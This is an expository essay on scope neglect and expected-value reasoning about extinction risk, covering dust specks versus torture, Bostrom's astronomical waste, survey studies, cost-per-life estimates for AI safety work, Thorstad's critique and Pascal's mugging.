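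Replacing each speck with a broken finger, while keeping the number at 3^^^3, tests whether the kind of harm matters. The number is just as hard to picture, so if that difficulty were the whole explanation, people should still choose to spare the one person from torture. Many would surely change their answer. Most respondents in Voorhoeve's survey made a similar distinction between paralysis and headaches.

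A debunker can explain this too. Suppose someone imagines 3^^^3 people as only a million. A million broken fingers may well seem worse than one person's torture, while a million dust specks don't. Someone who multiplied each harm by a million would therefore give both answers without believing that the harms differ in kind. The test shows that people don't ignore numbers completely, but they may still greatly underestimate very large ones.

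Comparing harms of similar severity helps show whether large numbers are the source of the difficulty. Suppose someone has to say how many dust specks, each in a different person's eye, would be as bad as one stubbed toe. If she says 500, she agrees that specks add up across people and has difficulty only when the harms differ more in severity. If she says no number would be enough, large numbers are probably not her problem, because the number needed to match such a small pain should be easy to picture.

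Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked participants to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people receiving pleasure would change their mind. The benefit to each person wasn't trivial, so this wasn't a failure to add up tiny amounts. But the study had only 14 participants, and they may have refused just because they were unwilling to hurt someone.

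Vinding adds that people are also biased in the other direction, because those who are comfortable can't imagine how bad extreme suffering is. Jacobo Timerman, a torture survivor, called it "a pain without points of reference". It would be one-sided to correct for the neglect of numbers but not of intensity. But 3^^^3 specks would still outweigh the torture even if people underrated it by a factor of a googol. Correcting for intensity can justify choosing the specks only if people are missing something about torture that no amount of discomfort could match, which is the claim in dispute.

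Vinding does think scope neglect matters in practice. Among a vast number of people who seem only mildly uncomfortable, some are probably suffering terribly, and an observer may underestimate how many. Yudkowsky's puzzle rules this out because everyone gets only a speck. But people may still be reluctant to inflict discomfort on so many because they sense that some would suffer terribly, so intuitions in favor of the torture need checking as well.

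### Multiplying or dividing

If people's feelings about large groups don't match their feelings about individuals, that alone doesn't show which should change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, raised this problem in *Shut Up and Divide?* (2010). Yudkowsky starts with strong concern for one individual and multiplies, but one could just as well start with the weak concern people feel for a large group, divide it by the number of individuals, and decide to care less about each.

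The offers in the bird survey imply two very different rates per bird, and applying either one throughout would make the answers consistent. The rate from the offers for 2,000 birds makes saving 200,000 worth $8,000, while the rate from the offers for 200,000 makes saving 2,000 worth 88 cents. Payments are a poor measure of value, but the same choice between rates arises with any measure on which concern rises less than proportionally with the numbers.

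If someone divides and concludes that each bird matters only a ninetieth as much as they thought, 200,000 birds still matter a hundred times as much as 2,000, so a donor with a fixed sum should still choose the larger program. Similarly, caring less about everyone's suffering by the same factor doesn't change whether the specks are worse than the torture. Dividing does change how much other people's interests matter compared with a person's own money, time and comfort. Dai's question is therefore mainly about how much to give up for others, and has little bearing on how to use what one gives.

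Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, defends multiplying in *On Caring* (2014). He considers how much he would do for one oil-soaked bird and multiplies that by the number of birds in need. The result is far larger than any concern he can feel. He concludes that his "care-o-meter" can't handle large numbers, and that caring about the world means acting on the size of its problems without waiting for his feelings to match. He compares this to courage, which means doing the right thing even when afraid.

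If Soares is right that caring isn't a feeling, people's weak feelings about a multitude don't show that they care little about it, so Dai can't divide those feelings by the number of individuals to find how much people care about each one. But Soares's own multiplication starts from his feelings about a single bird. He trusts those feelings and overrides his feelings about thousands of birds, so he needs some reason to think his feelings are more reliable about one.

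Broome and Huemer's diagnosis suggests that because people can picture one bird in distress, their feeling about it is at least a response to what is happening to it, while their feeling about 200,000 birds isn't a response to anything like that number. But someone who can picture a bird may still care about it too much or too little. A person who would pay $3 to save one bird might learn that this commits her to paying $600,000 to save 200,000 and sensibly decide that $3 was too much. She could revise both figures until she found a rate she was willing to accept.

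Dividing is also more arbitrary, because the answer depends on the size of the group someone starts with. Dividing the offers for 20,000 birds gives a value per bird about nine times as high as dividing the offers for 200,000. If people would also offer about $88 to save all 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway, each bird would be worth about a thousandth of a cent. No group is the obvious one to choose, whereas multiplying naturally starts from a single individual.

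The best reason not to divide our concern for humanity among individual lives is that few people would accept the result. Someone who felt only a modest concern for all 8 billion people alive, and divided it equally among them, would conclude that saving a child drowning in front of her was hardly worth getting her shoes wet. But the child has just as much to lose, however little anyone can feel about billions of strangers. This favors keeping one's concern for the individual and extending it to everyone else. It doesn't settle how much of her own life a person must give up for them, because even someone who would ruin her shoes for any child may not owe every child everything she has.

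## How multiplying put extinction first

If every life counts the same however many others there are, the biggest possible rescue is one that saves everybody. Yudkowsky's posts on scope mention this only in passing. Nick Bostrom had published the arithmetic behind it four years earlier in a philosophy journal, in the 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which did not rely on the surveys about saving birds.

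### Bostrom's empty stars

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if civilization spread to other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, slightly more than Earth does now, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

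He also made a less cautious estimate that included minds running on computers. A computer using all of a star's energy might perform 10^42 operations a second, and he assumed that one human mind would need 10^17. That allows 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in the supercluster.

The obvious conclusion is that humanity should hurry. Bostrom argued that safety matters far more, because delay loses a sliver of the future and extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last one billion, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing it is worth a delay of ten million years. For a utilitarian, he concluded, the instruction to maximize expected utility reduces to "Minimize existential risk!" (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would cost, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

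Bostrom's argument depends on adding up lives and weighting them by probability, the same two rules that Yudkowsky later defended. He acknowledges that it requires counting one person's welfare no less because many other people are happy too. It also requires counting a life in the distant future as much as one today, though he thinks both conditions could be relaxed somewhat. Someone who puts a low enough limit on the total value of happy lives can reject the conclusion, just as someone who limits the total badness of dust specks can reject the argument for torture.

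The argument also assumes that a life that never begins is a loss. Bostrom considered utilitarians who deny this and care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and called existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern" on this view.

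He then partly took this back. There is perhaps a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, possibly for billions of years. If so, their stake in the future is astronomical too. But they would have a reason to want progress to be fast as well as safe, because a cure for aging would help them only if it came before they died.

### A number too big to feel

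Bostrom was writing about what is valuable, so he didn't need psychology. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited, uses psychology to explain why so few people act on the stakes. It describes the surveys about birds, lakes and wilderness, and gives the same mistaken figures for tap water as the blog post.

Yudkowsky then applies scope neglect to catastrophes. He quotes the Hungarian physiologist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about bombs killing a hundred million: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million." Yudkowsky writes that when a forecast death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million, people just see another zero and do not become ten times as determined to prevent it.

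Yudkowsky suspects that extinction also distorts people's thinking in a way that scope neglect doesn't explain. Someone who merely ignored numbers would be about as upset by extinction as by a flu epidemic, but people who would never hurt a child hear about a threat to the whole species and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He suggests that they associate the phrase "end of the world" with novels and prophecy, so they don't connect it with the deaths of their own friends and family. He calls this an anecdotal observation, and says that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risk but that somebody should.

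He covers future people in a few sentences at the end. He writes that the brain can't multiply by six billion, and that the stakes extend beyond those six billion to every galaxy humanity's descendants may reach. He doesn't argue there that people who might never be born count as much as living people.

Yudkowsky acknowledges in the chapter that psychology can show that people neglect scope but not how likely an asteroid strike is, which takes astronomy. As a warning, he cites his own earlier estimate of a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a statement he regarded by 2008 as "complete gibberish".

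Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director in 2011, also used the bird survey in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, his online book for newcomers. He wrote that people go by their feelings about one imagined bird when they should use "first-grade math". He uses the survey to show that human judgment is unreliable in general, and his case that AI is dangerous rests on other chapters.

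### Parfit's question in a survey

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran the kind of experiment Yudkowsky had asked for. In their first survey, 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. The researchers then tested their own version of Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

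Most people rank the outcomes in that order. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. He expected most people to choose the former, but he chose the latter because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end everything that might have followed. Schubert and colleagues say that people who agree with him find extinction "uniquely bad".

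They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. One was the plain version. Another replaced humans with zebras, and a third had people become unable to have children instead of dying. A fourth reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and the last promised that this future would be better than today in every way. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

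| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilization instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| A long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample. The researchers separately surveyed people devoted to reducing existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

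Participants who gave the usual answer to the plain question may have multiplied correctly but left out people who don't exist yet. The first catastrophe kills 80% of humanity and the second kills only another 20%, so anyone who counts only the victims should say that the first difference is four times as large. That answer isn't scope neglect. Some participants had overlooked future people, since a short reminder about the future more than doubled the share of British participants who judged the second difference larger. Others read the reminder and still gave the usual answer. The last version is harder to interpret because it told participants that there would be no wars, crime or depression, and few actual futures are likely to be that good.

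*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined how much priority people would give to preventing human extinction. When the question mentioned no other issue, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

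The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But the Americans said the chance would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to be the top priority, and the Chinese participants said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues tried to get 1,000 Americans to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths. Half of the participants first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for its prevention to be the top priority. This lowered the median probability they then required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Someone who went purely by expected deaths would require a probability about 8,000 times lower for the world than for the city. The exercise had no detectable effect on how participants divided resources between extinction and other problems,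 and neither did a short course in expected value in another experiment.

Yudkowsky could reasonably see scope neglect in these results. But a probability and a death toll aren't enough to set a priority, because some dangers are much harder to reduce than others. In one of the surveys, 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Someone could believe that and still think the money would do more good in hospitals.

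### Eight lives per dollar

In the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, presented a back-of-the-envelope estimate of what the money would achieve. A skeptical live report in The New Atlantis (2009) recorded a risk of 7% and about 7 billion lives affected. The reporter guessed that 7% was the chance of the world ending.

A LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, gives a different account of the figure. It attributes four probabilities to Salamon:

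- 80% that people eventually build AI, if nothing else wipes them out first
- 80% that AI without safeguards kills everyone
- 40% that people manage to create safeguards
- 30% that current work is what saves them

These figures multiply to 7.7%, which the post gives as 7%. By the post's estimate, then, work already under way has a 7% chance of saving humanity. The first two figures imply a 64% chance of extinction if nobody creates safeguards.

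The talk's best-known result also comes from a reader, who quoted a transcript in the comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." That is eight lives per dollar. If Salamon got this figure by dividing 7% of 7 billion lives by a total cost, the cost was about $61 million. The figure doesn't require counting future people, since nearly 7 billion people were already alive.

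Another commenter thought any calculation with such a result was probably wrong. On the LessWrong post, a reader said statements like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" had no content. The post's author worried that research suited to one kind of AI could make things worse if a different kind arrived first. Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but had also said the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew the claim of robustness and lowered her estimate, though she still considered it high.

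Others made similar calculations. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumes a 10% risk from AI and supposes that a hundred good papers, costing $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. Each dollar then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 / 10,000,000, or three in a billion. With 7 billion people alive, that is 21 lives per dollar. The post gives the figure as "a little over two", apparently by mistake, and its author was immediately suspicious of such a large number.

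*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a far less optimistic estimate. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, which spending $1 billion a year would reduce to 0.99%. The average person is 38 and can expect to live to about 70, so extinction now would eliminate 247 billion years of life. Each $1 billion saves about 330,000 of those years, or roughly $100,000 per life saved. That is about two million times the cost per life in the previous estimate. Neither estimate counts future people, so nearly all of the difference comes from different guesses about how much a dollar reduces the risk.

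### The same cut in risk, counted two ways

Suppose that $1 billion would lower the chance of everyone dying in the near future by one in a million, which is close to what the more cautious estimate assumes. If only people now alive count, this saves 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives, at $125,000 each. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate of 10^16 possible future lives of normal length, which Bostrom considers conservative. If those lives count too, the same cut in risk saves ten billion lives, at ten cents each.

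The two sums respond very differently to the guess about what money can do:

| Cut in risk from $1 billion | Counting people alive now | Adding 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 lives at $1,250 each | 10^12 lives at a tenth of a cent each |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 lives at $125,000 each | 10^10 lives at 10 cents each |
| 1 in a billion | 8 lives at $125 million each | 10 million lives at $100 each |

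Efforts to prevent extinction can be compared with global health programs. Commenters on *Can Bill Gates save a life for under USD2,000* name several organizations estimated to save a life for less than that. At $2,000 a life, $1 billion spent on a disease such as malaria saves 500,000 people. If only people now alive count, spending the same money on preventing extinction saves a larger expected number of lives in the first row of the table and a far smaller number in the other two. The two are equal when $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by one in 16,000. Counting years of life instead of lives increases the reduction needed, because a young child saved from malaria usually has more years ahead than the average person.

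With future people included, extinction wins in every row, and would go on winning until the cut fell to one in 20 billion. (Whether anyone should be guided by chances that small is disputed, under the name of Pascal's mugging.)

Poverty relief is harder to compare, because it mostly improves lives instead of saving them. For $1 billion, a charity could give $1,000 each to a million poor people. Someone who counts only people alive today might well prefer that to saving 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting future people raises the expected number to ten billion, and it would be hard to prefer the cash grants to that.

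The same goes for the harm AI already does, such as when a biased system rejects a loan application or a worker loses a job to a machine. A cheap remedy that helps millions of people could come out ahead on the first sum, but it can do so on the second only if it also affects how likely humanity is to survive or how well things go in the long run.

Much of the case for spending money to prevent extinction doesn't depend on the second sum. According to *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), US government agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen. At that rate, the death of every American would be a loss of $1,300 trillion. A millionth of that is $1.3 billion, so the program in the table's middle row would be worth its cost to a government that cared only about its own citizens.

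The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) calculates that if the danger is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works.

But a program that saves a life for $2,000 passes the same test far more easily. Showing that preventing extinction is worth the money doesn't show that it should come before preventing malaria. Putting extinction first requires either an optimistic estimate like Salamon's or counting future people as well as the living.

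Counting future people also gives a reason why extinction might deserve more attention than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. According to notes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2013), disasters from which humanity would recover can be compared fairly directly with funding mosquito nets, while the importance of existential risks depends more on how one values future generations. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he prefers to focus on global catastrophes in general.

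### People who may never be born

Yudkowsky's argument that two lives are worth twice one was about people in danger. Someone who will never exist isn't in danger, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to miss the lives that didn't happen. Many people are unsure whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

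One reply is that almost everyone thinks the prospect of a child living in constant agony is a reason not to create that child, even though nobody would be wronged by never being born. If a terrible life is a reason against creating someone, it seems arbitrary to deny that a wonderful life is a reason in favor. People who reject the second sum have to accept that asymmetry or explain it.

Someone can also regret the loss of the future without counting the people in it. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, two of the most popular reasons participants gave for thinking extinction bad were that all human progress would be lost and that humanity has a duty to protect future generations. Losing everything people have built could be very bad without being a million times worse if the future would have held a million times as many people.

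Suppose someone considers the loss of humanity's future as bad as 80 billion deaths, ten times the number of people alive. She agrees with Parfit that the difference between losing 80% of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than the difference between losing no one and losing 80%. Yet in the middle row of the table, she would value the program as much as saving 88,000 lives, at about $11,000 each, and would still give to the malaria charity first. To put preventing extinction above everything else, one has to let the value of the future grow with the number of people in it, as well as find extinction uniquely bad.

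### Thorstad and the risks that come later

The second sum also depends on the assumption that humanity, if saved from one disaster, will have a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, he argues that if the risk of extinction is high, the future will probably be short, and if it is low, there is little risk to remove.

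A simple model shows how the two effects cancel out. Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4 centuries' worth of value, and with a risk of 1% it comes to 99. If people halve the risk for this century only, the totals rise to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and 0.995/0.01 = 99.5. The gain is half a century's worth of value in both cases, and eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain just one century's worth.

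That is still a lot of good, but it isn't astronomical. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century, and the program that cuts extinction risk by one in a million costs $1 billion. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this one secures an expected 5 centuries, or 50 billion lives. The program then saves an expected 50,000 lives at $20,000 each, and spending on malaria does more good. If the risk is 1%, the program saves an expected million lives at $1,000 each, narrowly beating malaria spending. An expected 10^16 lives would require humanity to last about a million centuries at that population, which means a risk of around one in a million per century.

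Thorstad also considers what happens if today's efforts lower the risk in later centuries too, if the risk is high, or if each century is more valuable than the last. He finds that none of these changes makes reducing existential risk by far the best use of resources. Defenders of the large numbers usually rely on a stronger assumption, that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" after which the risk will fall steeply and stay low.

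A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a post about another of Thorstad's papers, finds it strange to keep extinction risk constant while humanity grows, since 10^20 people should be harder to wipe out than 10^10. This argument is convincing for an asteroid or a virus, which would be unlikely to reach every settled planet, but less convincing for a hostile AI, which might be able to go wherever people can.

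Those who worried about AI in 2009 had their own reason to expect a time of perils. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, another talk from that year, Salamon said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (machines rapidly designing ever smarter machines) would destroy practically everything people care about, and that a controlled one could save it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about her estimate wrote that a successful AI would also solve all the other existential risks. If that is right, building AI safely would secure a very long future, and Thorstad's model doesn't apply. But the enormous value of the future then depends on a forecast about what AI will do, so that value isn't an independent reason to work on AI.

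### Did the arithmetic come first?

The order of events suggests that multiplication did not convince Yudkowsky that AI was dangerous. He helped found his institute in 2000 to speed up AI development, and it turned to managing the risks in 2005, according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the 2008 chapter, he recalls that AI at first gave him "not the least anxiety" and that he worried more about an engineered virus. He says he changed his mind after working through the problems in much greater detail, and came to think that the technologies with the greatest benefits also had the most difficult risks. He had drafted the chapter by August 2006, before his first post about the birds in May 2007.

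His sense that the stakes were enormous may still have drawn him to AI, since he had expected it to bring the largest benefits of all. But the same stakes had once seemed to him a reason to hurry. Multiplying can support either speed or caution, depending on a person's beliefs about the danger. In the first half of his paper, Bostrom uses it to argue that developing technology is as urgent as possible. In the second half, he adds the risk of extinction and concludes that safety comes first.

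Salamon's talk on the intelligence explosion is mainly about the danger itself. She says that most goals a powerful AI might have would be better served by rearranging the matter people are made of, so almost any AI not specifically designed to spare humanity would probably destroy it. She mentions the number of lives at stake only near the end. Someone who accepts her argument about the danger doesn't need to count future people in distant galaxies to consider it an emergency, because the disaster would be likely to kill everyone now alive.

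Bostrom relied more on multiplication. In *Existential Risks*, he had already called the worst catastrophes in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Astronomical Waste* argues from the size of the future that existential risks in general are important. It doesn't argue that AI is the worst of them, so a reader persuaded by it could just as well have gone to work on pandemics or nuclear war.

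It probably also mattered to people who came to the cause later. The Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal quoted the investor Peter Thiel, one of its donors, calling it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy." In the comments, a reader, Peter Wildeford, wrote that he would give his money to the institute if the figure of eight lives per dollar was true. That was a sensible condition, but he couldn't establish by multiplication whether it was met. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky had agreed that the risks from AI were enormous but doubted that donating to the institute would do much good.

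## Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

A donor who multiplies probabilities by stakes might give despite doubts like Karnofsky's. If the stakes are big enough, even a very small chance of success can have a higher expected value than any other use of the money. Yudkowsky described a problem with this reasoning on 19 October 2007, eleven days before he asked his readers about dust specks and three months before he told them to shut up and multiply.

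### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The name comes from the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the reward for being right would be infinite.

The number of people under threat, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow than the number of dust specks, 3^^^3. Both numbers appear in a list that starts with 3, where each later entry is an exponential tower of threes whose height is the previous entry. The second entry is about 7.6 trillion, the third is 3^^^3, and the entry at position 3^^^3 is 3^^^^3.

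Suppose the five dollars could go instead to a malaria charity that saves a life for $2,000, so that it would save 1/400 of a life on average. Paying the stranger does more good if the chance that it saves everyone is higher than this:

| People under threat | Chance at which paying matches the charity |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 3.2 trillion |
| 10^100 | 1 in 4 × 10^102 |
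| 3^^^^3 | 1 in 400 × 3^^^^3 |

Most people would readily put the probability that the stranger is honest below the first figure, and probably below the second. Ordinary disbelief would not put it below the last. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as would fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction leaves practically the same number. Even a tower of four threes has 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the fraction would remove only a few million of them.

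Bigger threats deserve somewhat less belief, but the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability falls. On the usual formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. A short program can describe 3^^^^3, and another arrow adds only a few bits. If someone adds up the expected value of every such possibility, each larger threat can contribute more than the last, and the sum never converges.

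Some of Yudkowsky's readers asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, since the stranger might just as well kill people after taking the money. One reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a tiny difference between the probability of the deaths after refusing and after paying is enough to favor paying, because the person deciding has to multiply that difference by 3^^^^3.

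Yudkowsky refused to pay the stranger. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'," he wrote, than hand over five dollars because it seemed rational. But he couldn't say which principle justified the refusal, and this worried him because he wanted to build an AI. A program that calculated expected value would have no reason to dismiss the stranger as a person would, and might neglect the whole Earth for a tiny chance of helping 3^^^^3 people elsewhere. He asked any philosophers who read the blog to help.

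Refusing the stranger is in tension with "shut up and multiply." Yudkowsky could consistently choose torture over dust specks and still refuse the stranger, because the specks are certain. But he also held that a possible harm should count in exact proportion to its probability, and he defended that rule in January 2008 without having solved the problem he had raised in October 2007.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger promises Pascal a finite reward and Pascal hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky thought the reward, a quintillion days of happiness, was too small to make the point, because he was willing to put the chance that a random person had the power to grant it below one in a quintillion.

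### Trading survival for a longer life

In Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), which he based on an argument by Wei Dai, a person has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. Unlike Pascal's mugger, the being who offers her a trade is completely reliable. If she pays a penny, her chance of survival will fall to 79.99992%, but her lifespan in years if she survives will become a 1 followed by 10^(10^10) zeros.

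That seems like a good trade, and so do the next ones, which are free. Each multiplies her chance of survival by 0.999999 and makes her possible lifespan incomparably longer. After about 2.3 billion trades, she has one chance in 10^1000 of surviving the hour. She would then pay another penny to get her original gamble back, which would leave her two cents poorer than when she started.

It doesn't help much if extra years matter less to her as her life gets longer. Even if the value of a life grows only with the logarithm of its length, the first trade raises that value from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). To escape near-certain death, she has to refuse a trade at some point, giving up an immensely longer life to avoid a tiny drop in her chance of survival.

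Yudkowsky found the choice between torture and dust specks obvious, but this one confused him. One commenter would have stopped trading at about a 79% chance of survival, and another would probably have accepted every trade. A third suggested that Yudkowsky had seen how foolish scope insensitivity was and jumped to the opposite extreme, where additional amounts of something never count for less than earlier ones. There might be a sensible position between the two.

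### A limit on value or a limit on probability

One such position limits how good or bad things can be, like the ceiling some philosophers put on the badness of dust specks. Suppose the badness of *n* deaths is *n*/(*n* + 1 trillion). The first death then has a badness of about a trillionth, and the total never exceeds 1, however many people die. Under this formula, paying the mugger is better than giving to the malaria charity only if the chance of saving everyone is above 1 in 400 trillion, and a sensible person can think the chance is lower.

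The limit causes a problem when the disaster is likely. Nine trillion deaths score 0.9, so someone with these values would prefer an 89% chance of 3^^^^3 deaths to the certainty of nine trillion. Lowering the limit makes muggers easier to refuse, but it also reduces how much a vast future for humanity can be worth. A donor who wants the limit low enough to refuse muggers and high enough to value that future needs some other reason for setting it there.

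Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own instinct worked this way. But effects too small to count separately can matter together, as with the pile of 10 million painkillers. If a million donors jointly lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, each of them would, under this rule, ignore her share of one in a trillion.

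A threshold also makes the Lifespan Dilemma stranger, because a survival chance just above it could be worth almost any sacrifice, while one just below it would be worth nothing.

### A penalty for being important

The remaining repairs change what people should believe. In 2007 Yudkowsky considered treating a hypothesis as less probable if simulating it would take a lot of computation. He called this "a hack" because it solves the problem although nothing suggests it is true. The rule would also make distant galaxies less probable, since simulating lights painted on a backdrop would take much less computation.

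Hanson's proposal has a better rationale. Out of *N* people, only a few can decide what happens to all the others. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance that she is one of those few at roughly 1 in *N*. When she multiplies this by the *N* lives at stake, *N* cancels out. How seriously she should take a mugger then depends on the strength of his evidence, however many people he mentions.

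Yudkowsky explored a drawback of assigning such offers tiny probabilities in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When his victim refuses, he tears a fiery hole in the sky. The victim is impressed but still doesn't believe the offer. The victim would need around a googol bits of evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, and human eyes send the brain only about a million bits a second.

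A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. He has to reject them too, because if they are right, humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, and people alive today would be able to decide whether those descendants ever exist.

Hanson's penalty causes less trouble when the numbers come from known physics. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly hundred billion people who have lived on Earth. The chance of being one of them, before considering any evidence, is then around 10^-68. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person's eyes deliver in less than a thousandth of a second. So someone who accepts the penalty can still believe that people alive now could decide a vast future. Yudkowsky was not happy with the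 penalty, but he had no better proposal than to combine it with the penalty for complexity.

A blunter version is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this, but concedes that it won't rule out every low-probability gamble. If the probability of a payoff falls more slowly than its size grows, some gambles will still look worth taking.

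### Karnofsky's noisy estimates

Karnofsky argued that the problem was the estimates people multiply. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a new restaurant with three five-star reviews to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars. The older one is the better bet, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews, at its average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

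Karnofsky wanted to treat estimates of how much good a donation does in the same way. Suppose that, from experience, a person expects the value of her possible actions to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that one action is worth *X*, and the error in that estimate also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of *s*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The person should average her starting expectation and the estimate, giving each a weight equal to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

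adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*s*²) / (1 + 1/*s*²) = *X* / (1 + *s*²).

If *X* is 10 and *s* is 1, the adjusted value is 5. If *s* is 10, so that the action could easily be worth nothing or 20, the adjusted value is about 0.1. Karnofsky thinks that the possible error in a mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, so *s* equals *X*:

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if *s* = 1 | Adjusted value if *s* = *X* |
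|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, a more extravagant claim deserves less weight. By contrast, allowing a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless only divides its expected value by 10,000, and the mugger can make up for that by adding four zeros to the promised payoff.

The adjustment depends heavily on the bell curve. Under Karnofsky's assumptions, fewer than one action in 10^23 is worth more than 10. If exceptional opportunities are more common than that, people who use the formula will dismiss them along with the muggers. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but said a bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's.

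Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the starting expectation matters even for ordinary charities. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that only 5% of charities in the field do as well. If nearly all charities in the field fall within a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500, compared with $260 if the range is only tenfold.

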